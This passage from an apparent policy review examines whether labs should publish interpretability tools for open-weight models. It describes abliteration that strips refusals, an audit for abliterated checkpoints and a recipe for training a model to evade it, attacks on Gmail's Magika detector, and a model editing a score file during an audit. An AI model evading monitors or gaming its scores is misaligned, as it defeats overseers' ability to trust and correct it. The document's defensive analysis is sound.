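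How much harm these models do is harder to establish. 10a Labs found 1,643 public software projects that use them and classed 25% as explicitly malicious, but a language model did the classifying and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements. The potential harm has grown since 2024, when Arditi and colleagues thought the risk of misuse might be relatively low but could soon become significant. In September 2026, as Stokel-Walker reports, Anthropic found that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 could exploit known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In separate tests, with its safety restrictions removed, it complied with every harmful request. Arditi said he felt "a bit torn" about abliterated models being on Hugging Face.

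Publication has also led to defences. *LLM Security Tool Blocks 85% of Abliteration Attacks* (Voss, 2026) describes one from Carnegie Mellon University that cut the success rate of a standard form of abliteration on Llama 3 from 85% to 1.8%. The success rate of an automated tool fell from 88.7% to 18%. However, a developer has to apply such a defence before releasing the weights, so it can't protect the copies people already have.

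Abliteration is an imperfect guide to evasion because it involves no deception. People who download an abliterated model get what they wanted at once, without having to get past an inspector. The count of 5,000 abliterated models therefore probably overstates the demand for evasive ones by a wide margin.

### Detecting an abliterated checkpoint

The research that made abliteration possible also helps people detect it. Hurtado (2026), in *Has This Checkpoint Been Abliterated?*, built an audit that a model hub could run on an upload before anyone uses it. The auditor needs the uploaded checkpoint and a trusted reference, normally the parent model, and takes two measurements.

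One uses activations. In a model that refuses, harmful and harmless prompts produce activations that lie far apart along the refusal direction. The audit measures this gap in both models, averaged over the middle layers, and divides:

ρ = gap(checkpoint) / gap(reference)

The ratio is near 1 if the checkpoint's refusals are intact and falls towards 0 as they disappear. The other measurement uses the weights. The auditor subtracts the checkpoint's weight matrices from the reference's and calculates how much of the change lies along a single direction:

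E₁ = σ₁² / (σ₁² + σ₂² + …)

Here the σ's are the singular values of the difference, largest first. Each gives the size of the change along one independent direction. A narrow edit gives a value near 1, and a diffuse edit gives a much lower value.

Suppose a reference has a gap of 8 and a checkpoint a gap of 2, so ρ = 0.25. If the change in weights has singular values 3, 1 and 1, then E₁ = 9/11, or about 0.82. To combine the two, the audit counts how many standard deviations each lies from the average of a comparison group:

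s = z(−ρ) + z(E₁)

If the group's ρ averaged 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.3, and its E₁ averaged 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the checkpoint would score 1.5 + 1.1 = 2.6, well above average. A high score means the checkpoint probably no longer refuses.

The measurements compensate for each other's weaknesses. The activation gap is specific to refusal, but it tracks only one direction and misses some edits. The weight measurement detects most of the edits the gap misses, but it also registers harmless narrow edits and even training that makes a model refuse more.

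Hurtado assembled a registry of 273 public checkpoints from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families and from Qwen models trained on DeepSeek's output. A single workstation could fully process only 71 of them. Based on their answers, a separate guard model classified 57 as no longer refusing harmful requests. Hurtado compared these with 37 harmless fine-tunes and merged models.

The combined score reached an AUROC of 0.95, against 0.84 for the activation gap alone and 0.90 for the weights alone. At the chosen threshold, the audit caught 53 of the 57 uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 5 of the 37 harmless ones. Hurtado had chosen that threshold on the same checkpoints. In a fairer test, the threshold was set on all families but one and applied to the family left out. The audit then caught 90% of uncensored checkpoints and wrongly flagged 11% of harmless ones. Balanced accuracy, which averages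 the detection rate and the share of harmless checkpoints not flagged, was 0.89.

The four misses were ordinary abliterations whose makers had, as far as anyone knows, never heard of the audit, so they were probably accidental.

On a large hub, false alarms would be a bigger problem than these misses. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports 11,598 uncensored models among more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face, or about 1.7%. At that rate, the audit would correctly flag about 1,530 of 100,000 checkpoints and wrongly flag about 10,800, so only about one flag in eight would be right. Hurtado therefore recommends using the audit to choose which checkpoints a person should review, not to reject checkpoints automatically.

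The audit also depends on the reference. An honest mistake does little damage. When Hurtado compared an abliterated Qwen3 chat model with the raw base model instead of its true parent, E₁ fell from 1.0 to 0.77, and the audit still detected the abliteration. But an uploader who can choose the reference can make the audit useless, so a hub should get the reference from the original developer and verify it with a signed hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.

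Ordinary fine-tuning did not defeat the audit. Hurtado fine-tuned Qwen models in six runs, and the weight measurement stayed high even as the models stopped refusing. But Hurtado also showed that an owner of the weights who wanted to evade the audit could train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to pass both measurements while it still gave unsafe answers to all 20 harmful test prompts. This was one small model, so the result shows that evasion is possible but not how often it would work.

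Hurtado published the training recipe in the paper's appendix, shares the audit's code on request, and withheld the evading checkpoint and the harmful answers. Hurtado accepts that the recipe is new and so doesn't defend publishing it by pointing out that abliteration is already common. The argument is instead that only someone who already controls the weights can use the recipe, and that defenders gain more from a documented weakness than evaders do.

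Withholding an evasive model's checkpoint does little to stop skilled fine-tuners, who need only the recipe, but it does keep everyone else from copying the finished model. That may matter more than it seems, since 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 compressed copies for every uncensored original.

### Evasion is hard to see

Hurtado's evasive checkpoint and the models that McGuinness and colleagues trained all came from researchers testing detectors, so they don't show how often anyone else builds a checkpoint to pass a published probe or lens. The 10a Labs census doesn't show this either, because it relied heavily on keywords such as "uncensored" that uploaders use to attract downloads. Someone who had trained a dishonest bookkeeping assistant to pass a probe would label it as an ordinary bookkeeping assistant, so those keywords would miss it.

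The public would learn of such a case only if someone caught the checkpoint misbehaving, found out that it had passed a probe, established that the pass was deliberate, and published the finding. If each step had a 30% chance, 0.3⁴ = 0.8% of cases would become public. Even with 100 such checkpoints in circulation, there would be a 44% chance that nobody had documented any of them. The 30% is invented, and the steps may not be independent, but a lack of public cases would still be weak evidence that evasion is rare.

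Uploaders may also have little to evade at present, since model hubs may not be reading activations at all. Low demand for evasion today would not show what uploaders would do if hubs listed only models that passed a probe.

### A public model inside Gmail

In malware detection, people did have something to evade. Google published Magika, a small neural network that identifies file types, for anyone to download. Gmail used Magika to help decide which specialised malware scanner should examine an attachment. Magika doesn't detect malware itself, but if it misidentifies a PDF, the attachment may go to a scanner that can't recognise the threat.

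Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*, found that the public version of Magika and the one inside Gmail had identical weights. Using the public copy, they could fool Magika in 90% of cases by making small changes to a file. With Google's permission, they then sent a malicious file through Gmail to one of their own accounts.

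Magika's developers had never presented it as robust and had invited people to send examples that fooled it. Gmail adopted it for its accuracy, but its use there also required it to be robust, which it was not. A probe published for research could similarly end up screening uploads.

The researchers looked for a way to protect Gmail while leaving Magika public. They retrained the same network from a different random start and kept the new weights private. This cut the success rate to 35% for an attacker practising on a single public copy, but attackers who trained more copies regained most of their earlier success. Changing the network's design or the part of the file it reads helped mainly against attackers with little compute. This is the best available evidence on whether attackers can use a public detector as a stand-in for a private one. It shows that they can still do so when both detectors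 are trained the same way, although keeping the private weights secret slows them down.

A secret key worked much better. The private Magika scrambles a file's bytes with a key before the network reads them. It uses a single round of AES, a standard cipher, because more rounds made Magika noticeably less accurate. Against this version, even an attacker with a lot of compute had to make far larger changes to succeed 20% of the time. Google deployed the keyed version in Gmail and kept the attack code private, although universities can ask for it. Nasr and colleagues say that access to the public version no longer gives an attacker any advantage.

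Google had thus given a detector something like a cipher key, which published probes seem to lack. Linear scrambling would not protect a linear probe in the same way. Suppose a hub secretly swaps the first two entries of every activation and refits its probe. In the invoice example, h = (2, 1, −1) and w = (1, 0.5, −0.5), so w·h = 3. After the swap they are (1, 2, −1) and (0.5, 1, −0.5), and the product is still 3. The new probe gives every activation the same score as the old one, so any input that evaded the old probe also evades the new one. The scrambling would have to be nonlinear, and Nasr and colleagues are unsure whether their method would preserve accuracy on tasks with subtler patterns than file types.

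A person who attaches a file to an email also has no control over the network that reads it, whereas a fine-tuner controls the network that produces the activations. If training has made the activations for lies match those for honest answers, the inspector cannot separate them afterwards with any key.

The comparison fails most clearly on updates. Magika in Gmail runs on Google's servers, so when Google replaced it, every Gmail user got the fix at once and the old version stopped mattering. A hub that runs its own detector can update it the same way and rescan old uploads, though it can't recall a checkpoint that people downloaded before the new detector caught it. A firm that downloaded a probe gets no fix unless it installs one, and an evader can keep practising against the old file for as long as anyone relies on it.

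Nasr and colleagues also observe that very few real attackers have used this kind of method against a working system. The usual explanation is that attackers have easier options. Fine-tuners often have easier options too, such as hiding the bad behaviour behind a rare phrase.

### Who gets a deepfake detector

People who detect synthetic images, audio and video have had to decide who should have their tools. For *The Deepfake Detection Dilemma*, Leibowicz, McGregor and Ovadya (2021) consulted ten people from news organisations, technology companies and human rights work. The dilemma is that making a detector more accessible also makes it easier to evade. The table lists the paper's five levels of access, with what seems to be the nearest equivalent of each for a reading tool.

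| Who has access | Their assessment | Equivalent for a reading tool |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the trained detector | Any determined adversary can defeat it | A public probe or SAE |
| Anyone can query it without limit | Determined adversaries eventually defeat it | A website that scores any activation |
| The design is public but the weights are not | Only groups with research skills, data and compute can rebuild it | A paper without trained files |
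| Approved users have limited queries | Trusted groups can share results at little cost | A detector that an auditor hosts |
| One organisation keeps it secret | Hardest to evade, but it still misses unfamiliar fakes | A hub's private detector |

The third level protects reading tools much less than it protected deepfake detectors. Rebuilding a deepfake detector took a large collection of videos and a research team. Among reading tools, only large SAE suites and NLAs are similarly hard to rebuild.

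Secrecy didn't make the deepfake detectors accurate, either. In a 2020 contest run by Facebook, the entry that did best on videos Facebook had made for the contest scored about 83%. On videos from real users, it scored about 57% and fell to 905th place. The best entry on those videos scored about 65%, where guessing would give 50%. The detectors did worse on the users' videos because these were unlike the training examples, not because anyone had made them to get past a detector. Deception probes miss unfamiliar lies for the same reason.

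Leibowicz and colleagues recommend what they call "goldilocks exposure", because sharing too little slows research and leaves most defenders without good tools, while sharing too much lets every forger practise against the detectors. The strongest detectors would go to a small group of trusted organisations. Journalists and civil society groups would use weaker ones through a monitored service that limits the number of queries. The host can withdraw access from anyone who abuses the service, but a developer who has sent out the trained file can't tell whether a recipient has leaked it. This arrangement disadvantages people outside the trusted group, and Leibowicz and colleagues worry particularly about those in poorer countries.

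They use invented characters to illustrate how evasion spreads. A researcher publishes a generator that defeats every public detector, because she believes that exposing weaknesses leads to better systems. A student builds it into a free video editor to make funny clips. A propagandist and a school bully can then use the editor, though neither could have understood the research. Abliteration spread in much the same way three years later, from a research paper through hobbyists' libraries to a program that anyone could run.

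Leibowicz and colleagues would prefer to rely less on detectors. They suggest that software for making synthetic media should add a hidden signature or watermark to everything it produces, because checking for a known mark is far easier than looking for traces of forgery. This wouldn't stop a government that builds its own software, but it would catch propagandists and bullies. Hurtado's signed reference similarly lets the hub verify where the parent model came from instead of inferring it. But the signature covers only the parent, so the hub still has to find out what the fine-tuner did to it.

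The analogy with deepfakes probably makes publishing reading tools look more dangerous than it is. One of the main ways to build a generator is to train it against a detector, so a better public detector helps people make more realistic video, which artists want as much as forgers do. By contrast, training a bookkeeping assistant to pass a deception probe doesn't make it better at bookkeeping. Leibowicz and colleagues also reported expert judgement, illustrated with invented characters, and did not measure how often forgers use public detectors.

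## What laboratories and researchers decided when they released tools

Leibowicz and colleagues recommended giving the strongest deepfake detectors only to a small group of trusted organisations, but laboratories that make reading tools for open-weight models have mostly let anyone download them. The laboratories' papers, licences and model cards (the pages that describe files on a model hub) cover the benefits at length and the risks briefly, but they show what each laboratory held back and which dangers it considered.

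### Google's two suites

Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope under CC-BY-4.0, a standard licence that lets anyone use, change and share the files, even commercially, if they credit the source. The Gemma 2 models have a separate, custom licence. Lieberum and colleagues justify releasing so many SAEs partly by the high cost of training them. They also point out that some of the most ambitious earlier SAEs were built for proprietary models, so outsiders could not build on them, and that tracing a computation through a model requires an SAE at every layer, while most earlier work on modern models had covered only one layer.

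A few testers tried the SAEs before the launch and gave feedback. The paper's main text doesn't discuss how people might misuse them. Its list of open problems includes detecting and fixing jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to do something its developer trained it to refuse) and finding new ones. Under the heading "Red-teaming SAEs", the researchers ask whether SAEs find a model's true concepts and how well claims about features hold up, although red-teaming normally means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. None of their questions is about a model whose owner has trained it to pass an SAE-based check.

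Gemma Scope 2 followed in December 2025 under the same licence. McDougall and colleagues stored about 110 petabytes of data to make it, roughly five times as much as for the first suite. This time they had inspection more clearly in mind. The announcement expresses the hope that researchers will use the tools to audit AI agents. In the technical paper, McDougall and colleagues ask whether SAEs can show that a model is planning deceptively or pursuing hidden goals, and whether they can detect traces of fine-tuning.

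An SAE would be a poor guide to any of these things in a model fine-tuned to evade it, yet the new paper's main text doesn't discuss evasion either. The omission is reasonable for a research tool, provided nobody uses the tool to decide which checkpoints to trust.

### The features Goodfire removed

Goodfire, a company that develops interpretability tools, removed some features from its SAEs before releasing them. *Mapping the Latent Space of Llama 3.3 70B* (McGrath, Balsam and colleagues, 2024) gives the share removed as about 30% for the Llama 3.1 8B SAE and about 3.5% for the Llama 3.3 70B SAE. These figures include dead features, which never activate, so removing them has no effect. The paper doesn't include a count of dead features, so the percentages are only upper limits on how much harmful material Goodfire removed, and the difference between them may have little to do with harm.

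Most of the harmful features concerned graphic descriptions of criminal content. McGrath and colleagues traced them to the training data, a public collection of chatbot conversations called LMSYS-Chat-1M. They did not think open SAEs for the leading open models of the time meaningfully affected risks such as biological misuse or persuasion, because the models did not seem capable enough. Anyone releasing SAEs for a new model has to make that argument again, and open-weight models have become far more capable since December 2024. Goodfire promised to keep tracking these risks and to develop safety evaluations as its work grew.

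One of the company's own demonstrations also gives the argument some support. The researchers asked Llama 3.3 70B about the Andromeda Galaxy while strengthening a feature for talking like a pirate. At a strength of 0.6, most of the facts were still right. At 1 many were wrong, and at 1.4 all were, although the language model grading the answers for coherence and pirate style still gave high scores. If steering towards a harmful feature damages facts in the same way, it would be a poor way to get technical help with a crime, though it could still produce gruesome stories.

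The Qwen Team had a similar experience when it tried to steer a model towards better answers during reinforcement learning. *Qwen-Scope* reports that steering was not enough for tasks that need several exact steps of reasoning, and that it risked making the text less fluent. Making the model repeat itself endlessly was much easier, so the team used steering to produce bad examples for the model to learn to avoid. Pirate talk and repetition are both harmless, so these results only suggest what might happen with dangerous features.

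Google also used prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M but made a different choice about harmful features. McDougall and colleagues paired the prompts with answers written by Gemma to adapt their SAEs to the chat versions of Gemma 3, and their main text does not mention removing any features as harmful. Google's public announcement includes a feature for online scams and fraudulent emails as an example of how researchers can study the way a model recognises fraud. Goodfire might well have deleted that feature, since its stated policy covers features associated with malicious behaviour. Neither company has reported testing whether removing features makes misuse less likely.

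### What removal can achieve

Goodfire also runs a service called Ember, which lets people work with these features on the company's machines. According to McGrath's *Our Approach to Safety at Goodfire*, the company removes harmful features from Ember, filters users' inputs and the model's outputs, and considers requests from safety researchers who want to study the removed features. But anyone can download the SAE for layer 50 of Llama 3.3 70B. On its model card, Goodfire again offers safety researchers the removed features by email. Goodfire's filters don't apply when people run the SAE on their own computers, so removing harmful features is the only safeguard left.

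Removing a feature from a dictionary doesn't change the model. If someone deletes "agreeing with the user" from the invoice dictionary, the activation is still (2, 1, −1), and the 1 in the middle, which that feature used to pick out, still affects the answer. Anyone who can run the model can look for the same concept again.

Replacing a missing feature for a single known concept takes little work, since a few hundred labelled examples can be enough to train a good probe. Recovering all the missing features would take much more compute. But Goodfire has named the model, the layer and the public dataset it used, so a well-equipped group could train a comparable SAE without removing any features.

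Removing features, such as violent ones, from a labelled list probably works best against people browsing out of curiosity, who can't come across a feature that isn't listed. Goodfire provides its labels through Ember, where its other safeguards also apply, so the company can already filter the people whom removal is most likely to stop.

Removing features from a public release makes inspectors' work harder. A hosting company trying to detect requests for help with crime would want features that respond to criminal content. The Qwen Team used features of this kind in its own SAEs to classify toxic text in several languages. A host that relied on Goodfire's public file would have to do without them, or ask for access and hope that Goodfire counted it as a safety researcher. McGrath promises to evaluate requests carefully but gives no criteria.

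The features Goodfire removed could also have a use it doesn't mention. An approved auditor could use them as a private detector when inspecting checkpoints, and a fine-tuner with only the public file could not practise evading those exact features. This would give less protection if methods that evade the public features also tended to evade the private ones. Goodfire says it removed the features because of harmful content, so any protection against evasion would be a side effect.

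### Qwen's ban

The Qwen Team tried to restrict how people use its SAEs without removing anything. In a section on social impact, *Qwen-Scope* acknowledges that interpretability research does not yet provide sufficient safeguards against misuse. It prohibits using interpretability tools "for non-scientific research purposes to interfere with model capabilities" or to make or spread harmful information, including violent, pornographic and discriminatory content. Violators automatically lose their authorisation and bear the legal liability. The wording also appears as a caution on the *Qwen-Scope* model card.

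"Non-scientific research purposes" presumably means purposes other than scientific research. If so, a university group is allowed to train an evasive Qwen model to test a detector. A hosting company is also allowed to run the SAEs to look for signs of deception, because reading activations does not interfere with anything.

But the ban also seems to cover a company that uses the SAEs to improve a product, which much of the report encourages. The report's subtitle calls the features "development tools". In one demonstration, fine-tuning with SAE features cut a small Qwen model's rate of unwanted switching into Chinese from 0.81% to 0.22%. A developer who did the same for a commercial chatbot would be changing the model for a purpose other than research. The team surely didn't mean to forbid this, but the project owner keeps the right of final interpretation, so a cautious company can't settle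 the question by reading the text.

The ban wasn't written with evasion in mind, and its wording also fits evasion poorly. Someone who trains a dishonest bookkeeping assistant to pass an SAE check wants its abilities to stay unchanged, so it is debatable whether they have interfered with the model's capabilities. The team could argue that changing what the SAE reveals is interference too.

The project owner would have to enforce the ban, which would be difficult. Someone who steers a model on a private computer leaves no public trace. An uploaded checkpoint is visible, but the team would have to show that its maker had used the SAEs in training, which is seldom possible from the weights alone. A model hub could take down a checkpoint after a complaint, but copies can easily survive elsewhere, as those of the abliterated models have. The ban also applies only to people who use the team's files,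 so a fine-tuner who trains a substitute doesn't need the team's authorisation.

A ban like this has the most influence over companies with lawyers and public products, many of which might use SAEs to monitor a model. But someone building a checkpoint to defraud customers has already decided to break more serious rules. The ban may be most useful in giving a hub or a court a clear reason to act once other evidence has established the misuse.

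The model card also gives advice that matters more to inspectors than the ban does. The Qwen Team trained the SAEs for six of its seven models on base versions, and it tells users that these SAEs are reasonable to use in most situations for exploring checkpoints trained further. This advice is fair for research, but a firm examining an unfamiliar checkpoint would also need a warning about the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues found.

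### Anthropic's code and trained files

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) announced the Jacobian lens and came with code for fitting and applying it, as well as a demonstration on open-weight models. The code has the permissive Apache 2.0 licence and includes test prompts but no model weights. People can download fitted lenses from Neuronpedia or fit their own. For natural language autoencoders, Anthropic released both the code and trained autoencoders for four open-weight models: Qwen 2.5 7B, Gemma 3 12B, Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B.

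This difference makes sense, because an NLA is much harder to rebuild than a lens. The maker of one *jspace-lenses* collection fitted a lens to a 1.3-billion-parameter DeepSeek coding model overnight on an Apple laptop. Once the code was public, withholding a lens for a model of that size would have delayed an evader by only one night.

The announcement presents the lens as a way to catch misbehaviour but doesn't discuss whether publication could help someone evade it. During the audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, researchers asked the model to improve a system's performance score, and it edited the score file instead. As it typed the false values, the lens showed "manipulation". Anthropic calls the lens imperfect but hopes it will catch problems that other monitoring misses.

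The same announcement describes an experiment relevant to evasion. The researchers stopped a model partway through tasks and had it reflect on its choices. They trained it only on these reflections, not on its behaviour in the tasks. Afterwards the model behaved dishonestly less often, and the lens showed words such as "honest" and "integrity" during these tasks.

So training on text can change what a lens shows, even if the training never targets the lens. That matters for fine-tuning services, because their customers control only the training examples. In this experiment, the model's behaviour improved along with the readings. The experiment doesn't show whether a customer could make the lens produce the same reassuring words while the model kept lying.

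### Whose terms apply

A licence could in principle restrict evasion, but developers have not settled on one for reading tools. The table shows the terms they chose.

| Tool | Terms | What users must accept |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope, both releases | CC-BY-4.0 | Crediting the source |
| Goodfire's SAE for Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 3.3 Community License | Meta's conditions for the model |
| *Qwen-Scope* | Qwen licence | The licence and the written ban |
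| Neuronpedia's fitted lenses | MIT licence | Keeping the licence notice |
| Gemma lenses in *jspace-lenses* | Gemma Terms of Use | Google's conditions for the model |

The choices differ partly because it is unclear whether a model's licence conditions also apply to tools fitted to it. A volunteer who fitted lenses to several Gemma models treats the lenses as derived from Gemma's weights and therefore subject to Google's terms. Goodfire likewise released its SAE for a Llama model under Meta's licence. Neuronpedia's collection also includes a lens for a Llama model, but its page lists only the MIT licence, which has almost no conditions.

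This may not matter much. As the volunteer points out, nobody can use a Gemma lens without Gemma, and people have to accept Google's terms to get the model. A strict licence on the lens would mostly repeat those terms. The only thing it would add is a rule about inspection, such as a ban on training a model to pass the tool's inspection, and none of the terms described here includes one.

Open licences also make it hard to find out who has a tool. Hugging Face doesn't count downloads of Neuronpedia's lens folder, so not even the number of people who have the files is publicly known. Goodfire's arrangement lets the company see who has asked for the removed features, but it can't stop an approved researcher from passing them on.

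### What companies keep private

Companies tend to publish their methods for studying closed models but not the tools themselves. Kramár and colleagues described how they built probes for Gemini, but Google has not released them. Anthropic explained how it reads Claude with the Jacobian lens, but its public demonstration runs on open-weight models.

Researchers lose little when these tools are kept private, because they don't have the weights of Gemini or Claude and so can't compute the activations that the tools take as input. An evader who sends prompts to Gemini can't compute them either. Releasing a Gemini probe would do little for either of them, so readers can infer little from Google's decision to keep it private about how dangerous the company thinks publication would be.

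Deciding whether to publish a probe is harder for a company that hosts open-weight models and uses the probe to monitor them. Outsiders can compute the activations themselves, so with a published probe they could check how often it raises false alarms or misses unfamiliar lies. A fine-tuner could also use it to practise evading detection. The releases described here offer no guidance on this, because their makers published them for research and did not say that anyone was using them to screen customers' models.

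Gmail's keyed version of Magika is the clearest case of a company making a detector private for security. Google made that change only after researchers demonstrated an attack.

Researchers who attack detectors have made a different choice about what to release. Nasr and colleagues, like Hurtado, described the detector openly but withheld finished attack material, which most defenders don't need. A dictionary is harder to divide in this way, because the feature that helps a host recognise a scam could also help someone steer a model towards writing one.

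### The question on the form

NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, also uses its paper checklist to ask authors what safeguards accompany released models or data with a high risk of misuse, such as pretrained language models, image generators and scraped datasets. Authors can answer that the question does not apply because their paper poses no such risk.

Someone who has trained a probe or an SAE could answer "not applicable" in good faith. The form's question is about whether people could misuse the released item. A probe writes no malware and produces no fake images, and an SAE by itself produces only lists of numbers. However, releasing a detector may weaken an inspection elsewhere that the author may not know about. "Not applicable" is therefore weak evidence that anyone considered evasion and judged the risk to be low.

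Many important releases don't require this form. Goodfire announced its SAEs in a blog post, and Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope came out as the companies' own technical reports, so the companies chose which risks to discuss. Goodfire wrote about harmful content and dangerous capabilities, and the Qwen Team about interference and harmful information. The Qwen Team came closest to discussing evasion when it proposed that future work test whether SAE features and probes can reveal deception and hidden objectives "early and robustly", but it did not say whether "robustly" included cases where a model's owner was trying to hide them.

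It would be more useful to ask whether anyone relies on the released detector to decide what to trust. Most of the SAEs and lenses described here were probably not used this way when they were released. Magika was once Gmail began using it to route attachments, so Google would have had a reason to test the public copy for ways to evade it before attackers did.

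## Comparing release policies

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a spectrum of release options for models, from fully closed to fully open, with different risks and benefits at each point. A laboratory with a new reading tool has a similar range of options. This section compares six: full release, release with a stated threat model and a robustness test, release of the method without the weights, delayed release, access on request, and release alongside a private detector.

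Most published arguments about policies like these concern capability gains, not evasion. The worry is that publication will help someone build a more capable AI system or give criminals a dangerous one. Some of these arguments also apply to a fine-tuner who trains a checkpoint to pass inspection, but others support the opposite conclusion in that case.

### The 2023 debate on interpretability research

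In 2023, interpretability researchers debated whether to publish their work at all. They worried that a better understanding of neural networks would help companies build stronger models before anyone knew how to make those models safe. They barely discussed evasion by fine-tuners.

In *If interpretability research goes well, it may get dangerous*, Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued for keeping some interpretability research private. He supported the research, thought it was not yet close to any insight that would significantly improve capabilities, and accepted that secrecy would slow the field's growth. But he expected that if the field made enough progress to matter, it would find ways to make AI much more capable before it made AI safe, and that researchers would need to be working privately by then. He suggested that researchers from different organisations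 form a network, share findings freely within it, and promise not to use them to advance capabilities.

One reply to Soares argued that people underestimate the harm of secrecy because they think of interpretability as a theory that one great insight might complete. The commenter said much of it consists of software tools, which improve when thousands of people use them, complain about them and make small changes. The commenter compared them to early cars and to PyTorch, a widely used library for building neural networks, and would accept publication that brought capabilities forward by six months if it let everyone look inside their models fairly easily. Another commenter knew of only two papers in which interpretability had improved language models. Others preferred a compromise in which researchers would show the riskiest findings to a few trusted people first and publish the rest widely.

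*The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability*, a blog post, argues that interpretability, when used correctly, helps people make AI safe much more than it helps them make AI capable. The idea comes from biosecurity, where research on making viruses more dangerous mostly helps attackers, while better ventilation, protective equipment and broad-spectrum vaccines mostly help defenders. According to the post, general methods for understanding networks have a clear defender's advantage, but a very good understanding of one specific phenomenon may have almost none.

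This argument is weaker when the danger is evasion, because a published probe may stop working once someone trains against it, whereas ventilation removes a virus from a room even if the attacker has seen the building plans. The distinction between general and specific work is still useful. An evader would gain little from a general method but would want to download a specific deception probe that a hub relies on.

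The argument that tools improve through use also applies well to probes, lenses and dictionaries. The Jacobian lens improved within months of publication because other people could fit it, test it and change it.

Soares's argument doesn't apply well to evasion, because evasion comes from access to a particular detector, while capability gains come from ideas. Someone worried about capabilities would keep a new method private but might not mind releasing a finished probe, which contains very little insight, whereas someone worried about evasion would publish the method and withhold the probe. A laboratory that keeps its interpretability work private without specifying which risk concerns it could easily withhold the wrong thing.

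### Staged release of whole models

More recent proposals concern whole open-weight models. They also focus on capabilities, mainly how a model could help with cyberattacks or chemical and biological weapons.

In December 2026, the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek published conditions for releasing its future models. According to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026), the company compares each model with existing ones in four areas: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. It can release a model that is below the strongest open-weight model in an area. A model that matches or exceeds the strongest one needs further analysis, safeguards and approval. DeepSeek will publish the weights of a model that reaches the frontier only with documented evidence that the remaining risk is safely below its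 limits. It tests every candidate without the filters that protect its own website, because people who download the model can run it without them.

Cheng (2026), in *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源*, reports that for models in the middle tier, DeepSeek prefers safeguards that still work after release, considers releasing in stages, and requires approval from an ethics committee of at least seven members. DeepSeek also estimates how much each release adds to a risk and how much that risk has accumulated. Recording the accumulated risk partly answers Shevlane and Dafoe's objection to laboratories that justify a release by pointing to similar work that is already public.

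*A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), by the American company Thinking Machines Lab, proposes choosing "the most open option the evidence supports" at each stage. The stages include a monitored service, fine-tuning on the company's own machines, and access for vetted defenders. The company acknowledges that defenders need to work with capable models to prepare, but that every expansion of access also lets in more people who could misuse them. Before releasing its own Inkling models, it ran internal tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the models to find the worst they could do. It concluded that they were unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open-weight models. It also considered whether they would make existing harmful capabilities easier to use, which matters given the history of abliteration.

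Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, would keep open release for most models and limit downloads of the riskiest to credentialed researchers. Their examples are dbGaP and UK Biobank, which give only approved users access to sensitive medical data. Other researchers could experiment in a sandbox, an isolated environment where they can use a model without getting its weights. Özcan and colleagues point out that someone has to pay to run and monitor these arrangements.

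The case against restrictions is that they keep useful technology from the people who can least afford to replace it. Microsoft (2026) argued in a letter that open-weight models let startups, universities and public institutions build on advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier-model prices. This argument is even stronger for a suite of sparse autoencoders, since a university can rarely buy access to an equivalent.

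The risk limits in these proposals are of little help in deciding whether to release a probe, because a probe cannot write malware. They are relevant to steering, since a published feature might make a dangerous model more useful to a criminal. For evasion, the most useful practices to borrow are comparing a release with what people already have and, as DeepSeek does, testing a file under the conditions in which outsiders will use it.

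### Six policies for a reading tool

The table compares the six policies, assuming that the inspector's adversary is a fine-tuner with full control of the weights.

| Policy | Who gains | Who loses access | Evasion it prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full release | Everyone who can run the model | Nobody | None |
| Release with a threat model and robustness test | The same people, and especially inspectors choosing a tool | Nobody | None directly, but inspectors are less likely to trust a weak tool |
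| Method without weights | People with skill and compute | Students, small auditors and casual users | Practice by people who can't rebuild the tool |
| Delayed release | Early users first, everyone later | Outsiders during the delay | Practice before the release date |
| Access on request | Approved researchers and auditors | People without recognised credentials | Practice by people without approval, unless a copy leaks |
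| Release alongside a private detector | Researchers, and the inspector who has the private detector | Outsiders who want to check the private detector | Evasion that does not carry over to the private detector |

Full release is the usual choice, and researchers seldom defend it at length because they seldom see a risk. Three papers on SAEs, *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026), *ScopeSAE* (2026) and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), all say that the NeurIPS checklist's question about safeguards doesn't apply to them. That answer is reasonable for research code and experimental dictionaries that nobody uses to screen checkpoints, but it would be a poor one for a detector that a hub uses for screening.

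*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) comes closer to stating a threat model. It shows that explanations of a complicated network based on simplified ones can be fragile. Its ethics statement acknowledges that this finding could help an adversary make an interpretation misleading. The researchers still consider disclosure clearly beneficial, because the same insight lets others certify when they can trust an interpretation. Someone releasing a probe could write a similar statement in about an hour.

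A threat model for a reading tool should describe the adversary's powers and knowledge. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) proposes profiling the likely adversaries of an open-weight model before release, because released weights cannot be recalled. For reading tools, the profile should at least separate owners of the weights from customers of a fine-tuning service, since a tool that is adequate against customers could be unsafe to rely on against owners.

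The robustness test should then give testers the powers the threat model describes. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) treats survival under adversarial fine-tuning as the test that matters for any open-weight release. It also warns that an evaluation of the original model does not transfer to versions others derive from it, and that the developer gets no feedback on those versions. A probe's published AUROC has the same limitation because it was measured on the parent model, not the checkpoint an inspector will receive.

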